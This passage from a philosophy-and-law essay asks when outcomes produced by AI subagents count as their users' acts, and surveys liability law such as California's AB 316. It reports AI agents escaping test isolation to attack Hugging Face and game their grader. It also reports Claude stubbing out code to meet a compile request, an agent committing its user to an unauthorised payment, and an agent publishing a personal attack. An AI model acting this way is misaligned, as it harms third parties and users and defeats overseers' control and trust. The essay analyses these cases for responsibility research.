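Buckareff's account needs the least adjustment, because he wrote it to cover the consequences of actions as well as bodily movements. He says that an exercise of agency ends when the agent has reached her goal, or when the means she believes will achieve it are in place. The second condition makes it easier to attribute an outcome to someone who delegates. Once Ann has given her parcel to a courier she trusts, she can arguably stop guiding its delivery and still have sent it.

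Bishop's written definition fits less well. It requires that if information about the movement returns to anyone's mind, it returns to the first agent's. Suppose a system works all night and reports nothing to its user. If the system has no mind, the information reached nobody's mind, so the condition doesn't apply and the work may count as the user's own. If the system has a mind, the information reached its mind but not hers, so the work doesn't count as hers. It would be strange for the work to be the user's own only because her software had no mind, so the verdicts below follow Bishop's remarks on control instead.

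Except for authorization, the other accounts need little change because they already dealt with intermediaries who act after the first agent. In writing about authorization, Atenasio and Garcia-Godinez had in mind an intermediary who can accept a task or hold a power, and software may be able to do neither. One can still ask what the user showed she was willing to have done.

### A dictated command and a supervised port

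The four cases below differ in who set the goal and chose the means, whether the first agent could see and correct what was happening, and whether the system pursued a goal nobody had given it.

| Case | Goal | Means | Could the first agent see and correct? | An end not given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated command | User | User | Yes, at once | No |
| Port of Bun | Sumner | Sumner the method, Claude most of the code | Yes, throughout | No |
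| Davos sponsorship | User | System | No, he was asleep | Probably not |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Evaluators | Agents | Not in time | Yes, in part |

In the first case, a user tells an agent to rename a file and gives the agent the old and new names. Yao calls this pure tool use, because the person controls each step and the result is nearly deterministic. The language model could still refuse or make a mistake, so it is a little like Nina's helper. But nobody would hesitate to say the user renamed the file, and none of the accounts gives a reason to deny it.

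The second case is far larger. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and it consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it into another language, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a year. It took 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he was describing his employer's product.)

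Sumner decided to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the structure of the old program. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should translate into Rust, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Claude wrote the code at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute, so Sumner could not have read it all. He relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on two more copies of Claude for each change, whose only job was to find faults.

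Sumner also had to intervene. About two minutes after he started the translation of all the files, copies of Claude began running commands that interfered with each other's work, so he had the instructions changed. Later he asked Claude to make all the units of the program compile, and it met the request only literally, by replacing functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the copies that reviewed the work, and the problem was gone within a few hours.

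He says "I rewrote Bun in Rust," and in the same post he says that Claude wrote the code. Both statements sound natural because, as with Truman and the bomb, much depends on the verb. A person can rewrite a program through others but doesn't write a particular line that way.

On Bishop's view, the port as a whole was up to Sumner, since he could stop it or change its course at any time, though the individual lines were not. Sumner also meets Buckareff's condition, because he kept responding to what the system did until the port was finished. The reliability test is harder to apply because he did not expect the attempt to succeed, so he could hardly have already been able to translate a program of this size in a week or two. A reliability theorist could answer that the trial run, the reviewers and the tests made the process reliable before he accepted its result.

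His corrections also made the port depend more robustly on his decision, because the first mishap could have derailed an unattended run. Under the authorization accounts and Blomberg's symmetry argument, he is plainly responsible for the port, since he asked for it and foresaw it. A bug that slipped past the tests would be different, because he would not have intended or specifically foreseen it. But he knew that a million new lines would contain some bugs and chose to merge the code anyway.

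### A sponsorship and an attack

The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reports that Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small start-up, asked an AI agent at bedtime to arrange for him to give a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

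For any harmful step, Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from the system's log. Had a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the step, as means to an end? Was the step within the system's permissions? Did the system take a high-risk step, such as one with legal consequences or effects on other people, without asking for confirmation? If a chain connects the goal to the step, the system used an unauthorised means. If no chain does, or if the system took up a new final aim, it substituted its own objective. Sponsorship is a recognised way into an event like Davos, so Yao classes the payment as a means.

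None of the causal accounts makes the commitment Heyneman's intentional action, because he did not intend to buy a sponsorship. He may still have bought one unintentionally, just as the person who flipped the light switch alerted a burglar, and the organisers seem to have treated the agent's agreement as his. Even then, all he did himself was ask for a speech and go to bed. He also had no chance to stop the negotiation, and a process that can turn a request for a speech into a five-figure debt is not a reliable way to arrange speeches.

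Heyneman authorised the messages to people at Davos, but nothing he said extended to a payment of that size. He could have given the system authority to spend his money, which distinguishes him from the mafia boss in Garcia-Godinez's example, but he did not. The symmetry argument doesn't apply to the payment either, because he neither intended nor foresaw it. If he is responsible for it, that is because he carelessly left such a system unattended, which is closer to leaving the keys in a bulldozer than to telling Omar the truth.

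It is unclear whether the sponsorship depended robustly on the request, because the single evening on which Carla spoke to Leo provides very little evidence and nobody can rerun it. Researchers can, however, give an AI system the same request a hundred times in a simulated Davos and count the sponsorships. Robustness could therefore become measurable for this kind of intermediary.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the fourth case. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from each other. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Roughly 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that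 hosts AI models and data. They recognised that this was outside their assignment. METR thinks their main purpose was to learn how the test would mark their work.

(METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their text. They also relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read much of the material.)

Under Yao's rule, much of this looks like the Davos case on a larger scale. The evaluators set a task, and the agents wanted a passing mark and used the attack to find out how to get one. But a passing mark was of no use to the evaluators if the task was unsolved. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others. Their tasks gave them no reason to do this, so these agents seem to have been pursuing an end that nobody had given them.

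A case from February 2026, which Yao also discusses, shows that a system can shift from tool to independent agent partway through an interaction. An operator had let a coding agent find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog. When a software maintainer rejected its contribution, the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Yao therefore classifies each step of an interaction separately instead of the whole incident. The operator wanted the agent to propose fixes, but the attack served no goal the operator had set.

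The evaluators at OpenAI started the test but did not guide or authorise the attack, and presumably did not want it. They were not trying to attack Hugging Face and could not reliably have done so by launching a test. But the attack may still have depended quite robustly on the launch, as Victor's death did on Carla's light switch. Other agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, which suggests that some such board would have appeared even if events had gone a little differently.

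Under the symmetry argument, attribution to the evaluators depends entirely on what they could foresee. METR mentions earlier incidents during training but did not investigate them. If the staff who launched the test knew of similar behaviour, they are like the moneylender whose collector had broken people's arms before.

### Where the accounts agree

| Account | Dictated command | Port of Bun | Davos sponsorship | Attack on Hugging Face |
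|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop: was it up to the first agent? | Yes | Yes, as a whole | No | No |
| Aguilar: did it come about by a reliable route? | Yes | Probably, by the end | No | No |
| Buckareff: did the first agent start and guide it? | Yes | Yes | Started only | Started only |
| Robust dependence on the first agent's act | Yes | Yes, thanks to corrections | Unknown | Perhaps |
| Authorization | Yes | Yes | Contacts yes, payment no | No |
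| Symmetry: did the first agent intend and foresee it? | Yes | Yes | No | No, as far as is known |

The accounts disagree in theory about almost everything, but they nearly always give the same verdict in these cases. The number of choices left to the system doesn't explain the pattern. Claude made far more choices in the port of Bun than Heyneman's agent made overnight, yet the port is easier to attribute. Sumner could intervene along the way and got what he wanted, while Heyneman could not intervene and got something he did not want.

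Those two things occurred together in all four cases, so the cases cannot show which of them matters. Suppose Heyneman had told the agent that it could spend up to 30,000 francs on a sponsorship if nothing else worked, and had then gone to bed. He would have authorised the payment, and Blomberg would hold him responsible for it if Heyneman had thought it likely. On Bishop's test, whether he became a sponsor would still not have been up to him once he was asleep. Buckareff could say either that Heyneman stopped guiding too early or that he had put the means in place.

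Bishop's test seems to identify what a person does himself, while the other two identify what he is responsible for. An evaluator who launched the agents hoping they would attack Hugging Face would be an even clearer example, since he would not have carried out the attack himself but would be as much to blame as Stringer.

### Whether AI subagents have intentions

Hart and Honoré's rule applies only to free, deliberate and informed acts, and Peacocke's ban applies only to causal chains that run through another person's intentions. If AI systems have no intentions, neither applies to them, and a subagent is just a complicated part of the causal chain from the first agent to the outcome.

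Yao takes a version of this view, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared action. In Bratman's account, people act together when each intends that they do the thing together, their plans fit together, they respond to one another, they stay committed as long as the others do, and all of this is common knowledge. According to Yao, current AI systems have no such shared intentions or commitments but imitate them well enough to create a "functional illusion" of cooperation. The systems split a goal into steps and adjust to feedback, so users trust them as they would a partner and check their work less.

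The argument that AI systems cannot make commitments is persuasive about shared intentions, but it leaves open whether they can have intentions of their own. A cat stalking a bird shares no plan with anyone and owes nobody an explanation, yet it seems to be trying to catch the bird.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction. An agent needs a set of options, some influence on the world and, above all, adaptation, meaning that the expected consequences of its behaviour shape that behaviour. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler to keep his grass green. To test whether that is his goal, one could replace the grass with a kind that needs less water. If he then waters less, he was watering because of its effect on the grass.

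The agents in METR's investigation fit this description well. When a task could not be solved, they looked for another way to get a passing mark. They also wrongly believed that the marking program would check how they had reached their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack. It is hard to explain why they went to such trouble without mentioning this false belief, and the explanation has the same form as the one for the man bidding at the auction.

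Sumner relied on the same kind of explanation in practice. He writes that the copy of Claude that wrote a piece of code "wants the code to get accepted", so he had other copies review it, and they saw only the changes and not the author's reasoning. A defender of the tool view can say that "wants" is a figure of speech and that the arrangement would work just as well if it were, but the same must then be true of "intends" in any argument that a subagent's intentions break a chain.

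MacDermott and colleagues claim only that a system can be described as if it were an agent. They count bacteria and football teams as agents, and a thermostat as an agent to a small degree. They also hold that agency depends on which variables a model includes. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. Similarly, Heyneman's system looks like an agent if the model includes its negotiations with the businessman, but only like a link if the model includes just the request and the bill. This is a sensible way to study machines, but it can't settle whether Heyneman's responsibility stops at the system.

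They also ask why governments can pursue a project for decades while language agents such as Auto-GPT quickly went off course. The port of Bun shows how much agents have changed, since copies of Claude pursued one goal for 11 days. However, part of their coherence came from Sumner, who helped them.

On another view, the intermediary acts on its designer's intentions. Buckareff argued that a device implanted by a surgeon can carry out the surgeon's intentions by proxy. This account fits a device whose designer decided in advance what it would do, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided that agents should attack Hugging Face. Even if the developers wanted persistent agents and the attack was an instance of persistence, an intention that general would cover nearly anything a system did.

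Buckareff doesn't need the designer, though. If a computer controls a person as the neuroscientists control Plum, he treats it the same way he treats them, whether or not it is an agent. Pereboom had already imagined Plum being manipulated by a machine that came into being by chance, and he thought Plum would be no more responsible in that case. To decide whether the first agent acted, it seems enough to know whether something outside her took control. She can find out whether she guided the process without knowing whether her software has a mind.

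### Killer robots

The worry that nobody is responsible for a machine's choices is older than AI subagents, and philosophers first developed it in writing about weapons. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon chose its own targets and committed what would otherwise be a war crime, nobody could fairly be blamed. He reasoned that the programmer could not have predicted the choice, the commanding officer did not control it, and punishing the weapon makes no sense.

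Johannes Himmelreich replied in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a "merely minimal agent" does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same would have been. Such an agent can pursue goals but cannot bear responsibility. The functional accounts can therefore be right about what the machines do without the machines being anything like persons.

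He then rejects the premise that a commander has no control over whether the weapon causes harm. The control that responsibility requires is roughly that the outcome would follow the commander's decisions across a range of circumstances. The outcome can follow those decisions even if the weapon picks the target, just as it can follow a general's decisions when soldiers choose where to aim. The East German council had this kind of control over free human beings, so it would be surprising if a commander could not have it over minimal agents.

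This control varied widely across the four cases. Sumner had a great deal of it, because the port changed whenever he changed his instructions. Heyneman had a crude form. There would have been no sponsorship without his request, but he had set no limit that would have made the agent accept a meeting and refuse a bill. The evaluators could have prevented the attack by not running the test, but they had hardly any control over what the agents attacked.

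Himmelreich answers Sparrow's claim that a machine's choice takes control away from people. The argument is less successful at explaining when people are to blame because, like robustness, it leaves out what they foresee. A commander might have the kind of control Himmelreich describes without foreseeing that the weapon would cause harm.

Later writers have moved away from the commander's control over each outcome. Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) suggested that people and the machines they supervise act together, so responsibility for the machines should follow the model of human collaboration. Sebastian Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) grants that such machines have a supervised form of agency, but argues that people use them rather than collaborate with them, and that something can be both an agent and an instrument. Köhler's view fits the port of Bun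 better than Nyholm's, since Sumner never had to negotiate with Claude about whether there would be a port. It also fits the law of innocent agents, under which even the nurse's five-year-old son could be an instrument.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps. On their view, some harms are nobody's fault, and blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine to be riskier than it should have been. In the Hugging Face case, this would shift attention from whose act the attack was to whether OpenAI should have run that test with those precautions. That is a useful question, and answering it doesn't require deciding whether the agents had intentions. But this approach doesn't attribute the attack itself to anyone, and it may be too lenient toward a person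 who uses an unpredictable machine because she hopes for the harm.

### One more layer

Subagents can have subagents of their own. In METR's investigation, one agent set out to organise the others. It wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything", and it sent hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received an assignment that originated with this organiser, directly or through other agents. Sumner's port also had layers of delegation, since he asked Claude to write and revise the instructions that other copies of Claude followed.

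An extra layer can weaken or strengthen the link between a request and its outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each time one system hands a goal to another, the goal gets through intact nine times out of ten. After three hand-overs it is still intact about 73 per cent of the time. If reviewers catch and correct eight out of ten of the errors at each hand-over, the figure rises to about 94 per cent. The same contrast appears in practice. Sumner's additional copies checked the work against what he wanted, while the organiser's assignments directed other agents towards fooling the test. The effect of an added agent on attribution therefore depends largely on what the agent is there to do.

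Control is easier to lose, because an outcome is up to the user only if information about it reaches her through every layer in time for her to use it, and each system on the way summarises or leaves things out. A user who approves her agent's plan may not know that it includes handing a task to another agent, let alone what that agent will do.

Authorization raises the question of whether permission to act includes permission to delegate. Ann probably doesn't mind if her courier gives the parcel to a colleague, but a client who authorizes her solicitor to sign a lease may mind very much who signs. A user who gives an agent access to her bank account has rarely considered whether it may delegate. On Garcia-Godinez's account, an intermediary can pass on only the powers it has, so a subagent cannot have more authority to spend than the user gave the first agent. This gives her some protection,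 provided that somebody keeps track of the limits.

The number of agents may also be unclear. Some of the agents at OpenAI had identical tasks and called each other exact duplicates. The copies of Claude that wrote Bun's code and the copies that reviewed it were often the same model with different instructions and information. Peacocke and Brand never had to say whether a copy counts as someone else. On the functional account, an author that adapts its behaviour to get code accepted and a reviewer that adapts to find faults in it pursue different goals, so it is reasonable to count them as two agents. There is less reason to do so if two copies have the same goal and the same information.

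Adding layers of subagents affects the symmetry argument least. On Blomberg's view, if the user intends an outcome and foresees roughly how it will come about, it makes no difference whether her request passes through one system or five. The organiser does not reduce the blame of the people above it, either. If it is only a minimal agent, it bears no blame, and even if it could bear some, they would not bear less, because blame is not a fixed quantity. But more layers do make outcomes harder to foresee, so a person may be able to say truthfully that she did not foresee what happened. Adding the layers without knowing where they led is a separate charge, and in a long chain it may be the only one that anyone can prove.

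## From 2025: the law on AI autonomy as an excuse

In California, a user who is sued over harm involving her AI agents can no longer argue that the system caused the harm and she did not, even if she did not foresee what the agents would do. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, ruled out that argument by adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

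### What AB 316 bars

Under the statute, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. That includes both the agent that negotiated a sponsorship in Davos overnight and a search engine. The statute applies to civil claims, so a prosecutor cannot rely on it.

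The defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that some other person or entity was at fault. The version before the Senate in June 2025 contained only the ban, and these protections were added later. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), two business groups complained that courts might read the earlier version as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

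In the California State Assembly's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), staff explained that American tort law already allows a defendant to argue that an independent force broke the causal chain, and that the bill was a response to the prospect of defendants presenting an AI system as such a force. That defence would apply the 1959 rule on voluntary interventions to a machine instead of a second person. Staff called the bill largely preemptive because nobody had tested the defence in court.

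The Senate committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it either, but they mentioned that Air Canada had tried. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. It was an easy case, since the chatbot had only misstated a policy on the airline's website.

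### Why losing an excuse does not create a cause

A plaintiff in a negligence case must still prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The Assembly's staff illustrated this with an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it skips recommended safety protocols and doesn't properly test how the software handles construction zones. A car then meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The staff wrote that under AB 316 the pedestrian would win if she showed flaws in the design or testing, regardless of what the AI "decided".

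Suppose instead that XYZ had run every recommended test, and the software failed in conditions that no competent engineer would have thought to try. AB 316 would still bar the company from blaming the accident on the software's decision. But the pedestrian could no longer prove a breach, and XYZ could argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. She would probably lose in negligence, though she might still have a claim for a defective product, where the maker's care may not matter. Similarly, if a court barred the first assassin from arguing that the second one's free choice broke the chain of causation, the prosecutor would still have to show that the first assassin's shot woke the second.

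The staff sometimes overstated what the bill did. They expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and said the bill was meant to foreclose that argument, although the text in front of them preserved evidence about foreseeability. Perhaps a defendant may argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, but not that the AI caused it and he therefore did not. Judges will find these arguments hard to separate, because a system's freedom to choose its own steps is often why nobody foresaw the step it took.

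The provision on other people's fault raises the question of whether a jury could assign part of the fault to the software itself. Suppose a jury wanted to assign 50 per cent to XYZ, 20 per cent to the car's manufacturer and 30 per cent to the software. Nobody can collect money from software, so if its share reduced what XYZ owed, XYZ would regain part of the defence that the statute bars. A court will probably refuse to allow this, since the statute defines AI as a system and allows evidence only about a "person or entity".

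California's statute does not change how the law treats human intermediaries. If a chatbot gives a man a woman's address and he freely decides to go there and attack her, the chatbot's developer can still argue that he was at fault. The statute therefore treats a person's choice differently from a machine's, without asking whether machines have intentions. It refers to AI that allegedly "caused" a harm, rather than calling the AI a mere instrument, and bars only the inference that the defendant is therefore not liable.

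Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took a firmer view in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), writing that AI systems are tools and "not responsible actors". Yet they also expected AI to cause harms that its owner did not want and that no human design choice explained. They wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would claim that it had acted outside its duties, as employers sometimes claim about employees.

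### Liability gaps and defective products

A defendant has less need of an excuse when the claimant cannot prove her case. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, has separate parts on autonomy, on establishing causation and on the mental element that many legal claims require. The Commission warned of gaps in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. According to the law firm Wiggin, the paper treats complex supply chains as an added difficulty, and even when a likely defendant can be found, it may be hard to prove causation or what that defendant knew.

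A ban like California's would not close this kind of gap, because a claimant who cannot show which of five companies' decisions led to her loss will fail before any of them needs an excuse. The Commission raised the option of giving AI systems legal personality, so that a claimant could sue the system itself. Legal Cheek reports that the Commission thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify this, but that the idea might need discussing now. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, was more confident in existing law, concluding that the common law can cope with harm caused by AI. The Law Gazette reports that it too saw possible gaps in proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

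The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its revised Product Liability Directive, asks whether a product was defective. It makes businesses liable for damage that defective products cause to natural persons, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover its own losses. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date by a day.)

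The 2022 proposal for the directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, dealt with damage caused both by a defective product and by someone else's act or omission. It left intact national rules on recourse, which let a business that has paid the victim recover money from the other person. Recourse makes sense only if the business has to pay despite the other person's part in the harm. An AI system is hard to treat as that other person because it has no money to recover. If the AI system is the product, this approach treats it as an instrument, even if it planned every step. Its choices are part of how the product behaves, and the claimant must show that the behaviour was a defect.

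### The employee who drives off

The Californian staff's question about rogue AI resembles an old problem in employment law. Suppose Ann's courier works for a delivery firm, and on the way to her colleague he stops for a coffee and hits a parked car. The firm will normally have to pay, because he made only a small departure from a job he was about to resume, which lawyers call a detour. If he abandons the round to visit a friend on the coast and hits a car there, lawyers call it a frolic, and the firm is not liable because he was acting for himself.

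Yao applies this distinction to AI agents, as part of a scheme that matches types of interaction with existing legal rules:

- In pure tool use, such as the dictated command to rename a file, the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.
- In collaborative planning, a person and a system divide the planning between them. If the user sets the goal and the system picks the means, she resembles a client who hires an independent contractor. Such a client is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. If the system gives the advice and a person carries it out, the rules on professional negligence and misleading advice apply.
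- In autonomous drift, the system departs from anything the user asked for. This is the frolic. The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for designing a system that could drift without checking back.

When an AI gives advice, the human acts last. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Yao thinks a lawyer in that position is mainly to blame if the system had labelled the citations as unverified, but that the developer may share liability if the system presented them as real. The 1959 rule gives a similar result, because the misled lawyer's act would not be an informed one.

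The comparison with employees explains why the user is released better than it explains why the developer is liable. When a courier goes on a frolic, the victim can still sue the courier. Nobody can sue drifting software, so Yao has to use product law to find a defendant. Software that drifts therefore counts as an intervener between the user and the harm, but as its developer's instrument. OpenAI both built and launched the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so a finding of drift would not release the company.

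Yao welcomes AB 316 for rejecting autonomy as a complete excuse, but notes that it does not settle how to divide liability between user and developer. A Californian user who pleads that her agent went on a frolic also comes close to asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm, the defence that AB 316 rules out. Her better argument is that an employer answers only for what employees do within the scope of their job, so the plaintiff must show that the agent was acting within that scope. She would then be denying part of the claim rather than raising a defence.

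### Systems that answer for themselves

Mark Burgess (2026) goes further than Yao. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written in August 2026 after reports of AI agents escaping their containment, relies on Promise Theory, an approach Burgess uses to describe systems made of independent parts. The theory's basic rule is that no agent can make promises on another's behalf. From this rule he derives a "Downstream Principle" that the receiver makes the final choice in a chain, just as the person who throws a ball does not decide whether someone catches it.

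Burgess concludes that agents that make their own decisions are responsible for their choices, while agents that don't are fully determined by their users. He applies this to each part of an AI agent. The language model is responsible for responding to a prompt, and the software around it is responsible for acting on the response, because neither has to. This makes each part an intervener, as in the 1959 rule, but without that rule's exceptions. Burgess holds that even submission under threat of force rests on consent. By that standard, a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has chosen to accept the robber's demand, and it is unclear why the robber should answer for the loss.

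The claim that "it doesn't have to" is also doubtful for the software around the model. If nobody programmed that software to check commands before running them, it will run whatever command the model returns. Burgess gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" and the end user the final responsibility for using the chain. So the system's responsibility would change little in court today, though he imagines that the law might treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

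Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a way to hold AI systems accountable in practice. They argue that AI systems already make decisions and pursue goals of their own, so the law will sometimes need to influence them directly as well as through their owners. In their opening story, set in 2030, a user accepts an offer to speed up her home internet, and the AI starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Nobody can establish which AI authorised this, and some of the AIs involved no longer exist.

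The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would act only through a digital certificate, so every authorised action would be traceable to its owners. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp that had to pay damages would lose some of both. The systems running it would therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not they are conscious. The AI is an agent in its own right under this proposal, but the humans could still be liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

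The proposal depends on the A-corp having assets to lose. Someone who wanted a harmful result could give an A-corp a vague goal and very little money, so that the victim could recover almost nothing from it. The die-roll experiment suggests that some people would be tempted to do this. In such a case the owners' liability would matter most, and a court would again have to ask what they intended and foresaw.

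### Looking through the system

Roman law faced a version of this problem with slaves, who had no legal personality but could do business with a fund their master let them manage. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how creditors could sue the master. If the slave had acted on his orders, the master owed the whole debt. If the deal had only been part of managing the fund, he owed no more than the fund was worth. The master's liability depended on how much he had decided himself, although the slave made real choices in both cases.

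Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look through an AI system to the human choices behind it, without granting the system personhood. In their example, a user asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots to gather material, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted information. The bots cannot be sued. The user copied nothing, knew of no particular infringement, and could not supervise the bots. The developer can reply that CreatorBot has many lawful uses.

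They propose that courts treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A graph of everyone and everything involved then helps to divide culpability among developers, deployers and users. They draw partly on the doctrine of innocent agency, but they avoid deciding whether the system is an instrument or an intervener, because they treat its behaviour mainly as evidence about people.

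This works best for safety architecture. If CreatorBot had no check on copying protected files, someone decided to release it in that state. Goal-directedness is weaker evidence, because it may show what the ScraperBots were pursuing without showing that any human wanted it. The mother who sent the laudanum was guilty because she meant the baby to die, and the deceived nurse's innocence would not have made her guilty without that intention. In CreatorBot's case, there may be no human with a guilty mind.

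### Decisions made after the human has left

In the law of armed conflict, a break in the causal chain can keep a civilian from becoming a lawful target. Civilians are immune from direct attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and lose that protection only "for such time as" they do. For an act to count as direct participation, the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance requires, among other things, direct causation between the act and the harm. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) explain in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that an act meets this requirement if it brings about the harm in "one causal step", or if it is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does so, like the work of the crew behind a drone strike.

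But-for causation is neither necessary nor sufficient for direct participation. A person who finances weapons takes no direct part, even if the harm could not have happened without the money. A lookout at an ambush does take a direct part, even if the attackers could have managed without him. Someone who lays a mine also causes its harm directly, even if it explodes long after he has left.

Saito and colleagues test the requirement on three civilian hackers. The first uses a language model to help write an attack program and launches it himself. The second runs an AI agent that finds ways into a system, and approves each step before the agent takes it. Both meet the one-step standard, because a human makes the decisions that cause the harm. The third sets up a group of AI agents, gives them a goal and lets them act on their own. The agents then make the operative decisions, so harm does not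 follow in one step. The third hacker does not qualify by the other route either, because it assumes human participants further down the chain whose conduct the law can classify. He is therefore an indirect participant by default, like weapons manufacturers and scientists.

Saito and colleagues regard this as a failure of the framework, which is supposed to identify civilians who personally take part in fighting. This also makes the time limit hard to apply. If the hacker spends ten minutes starting the agents and they work for a week, it is unclear whether he is taking part for ten minutes or for the whole week.

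The mine complicates the case, since a man who lays one doesn't choose whom it kills or when. Saito and colleagues distinguish him from the third hacker because he built the operative decisions into the device, while the hacker left them to the agents. But hackers can leave more or fewer decisions to their agents. One who tells them to disable a particular radar network leaves them only the method, while one who asks them to damage the enemy's supplies also leaves them the target. Saito and colleagues propose a five-level scale for how much the human settles at the start, and argue that current technical tools for governing AI do not record this information. On such a scale, the hacker who names the radar network looks more like the man with the mine than like a weapons manufacturer.

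The framework thus treats autonomous agents as interveners, because it has no category for decisions that nobody makes in person. Still, a lawmaker might accept that result here and reject it in a civil court. AB 316 governs only who may use an excuse when someone claims damages. If the chain from the third hacker to the harm counts as direct, enemy soldiers may lawfully kill him while he is taking part. A lawmaker could consistently make him pay for all the damage his agents did and still refuse to make him a lawful target.
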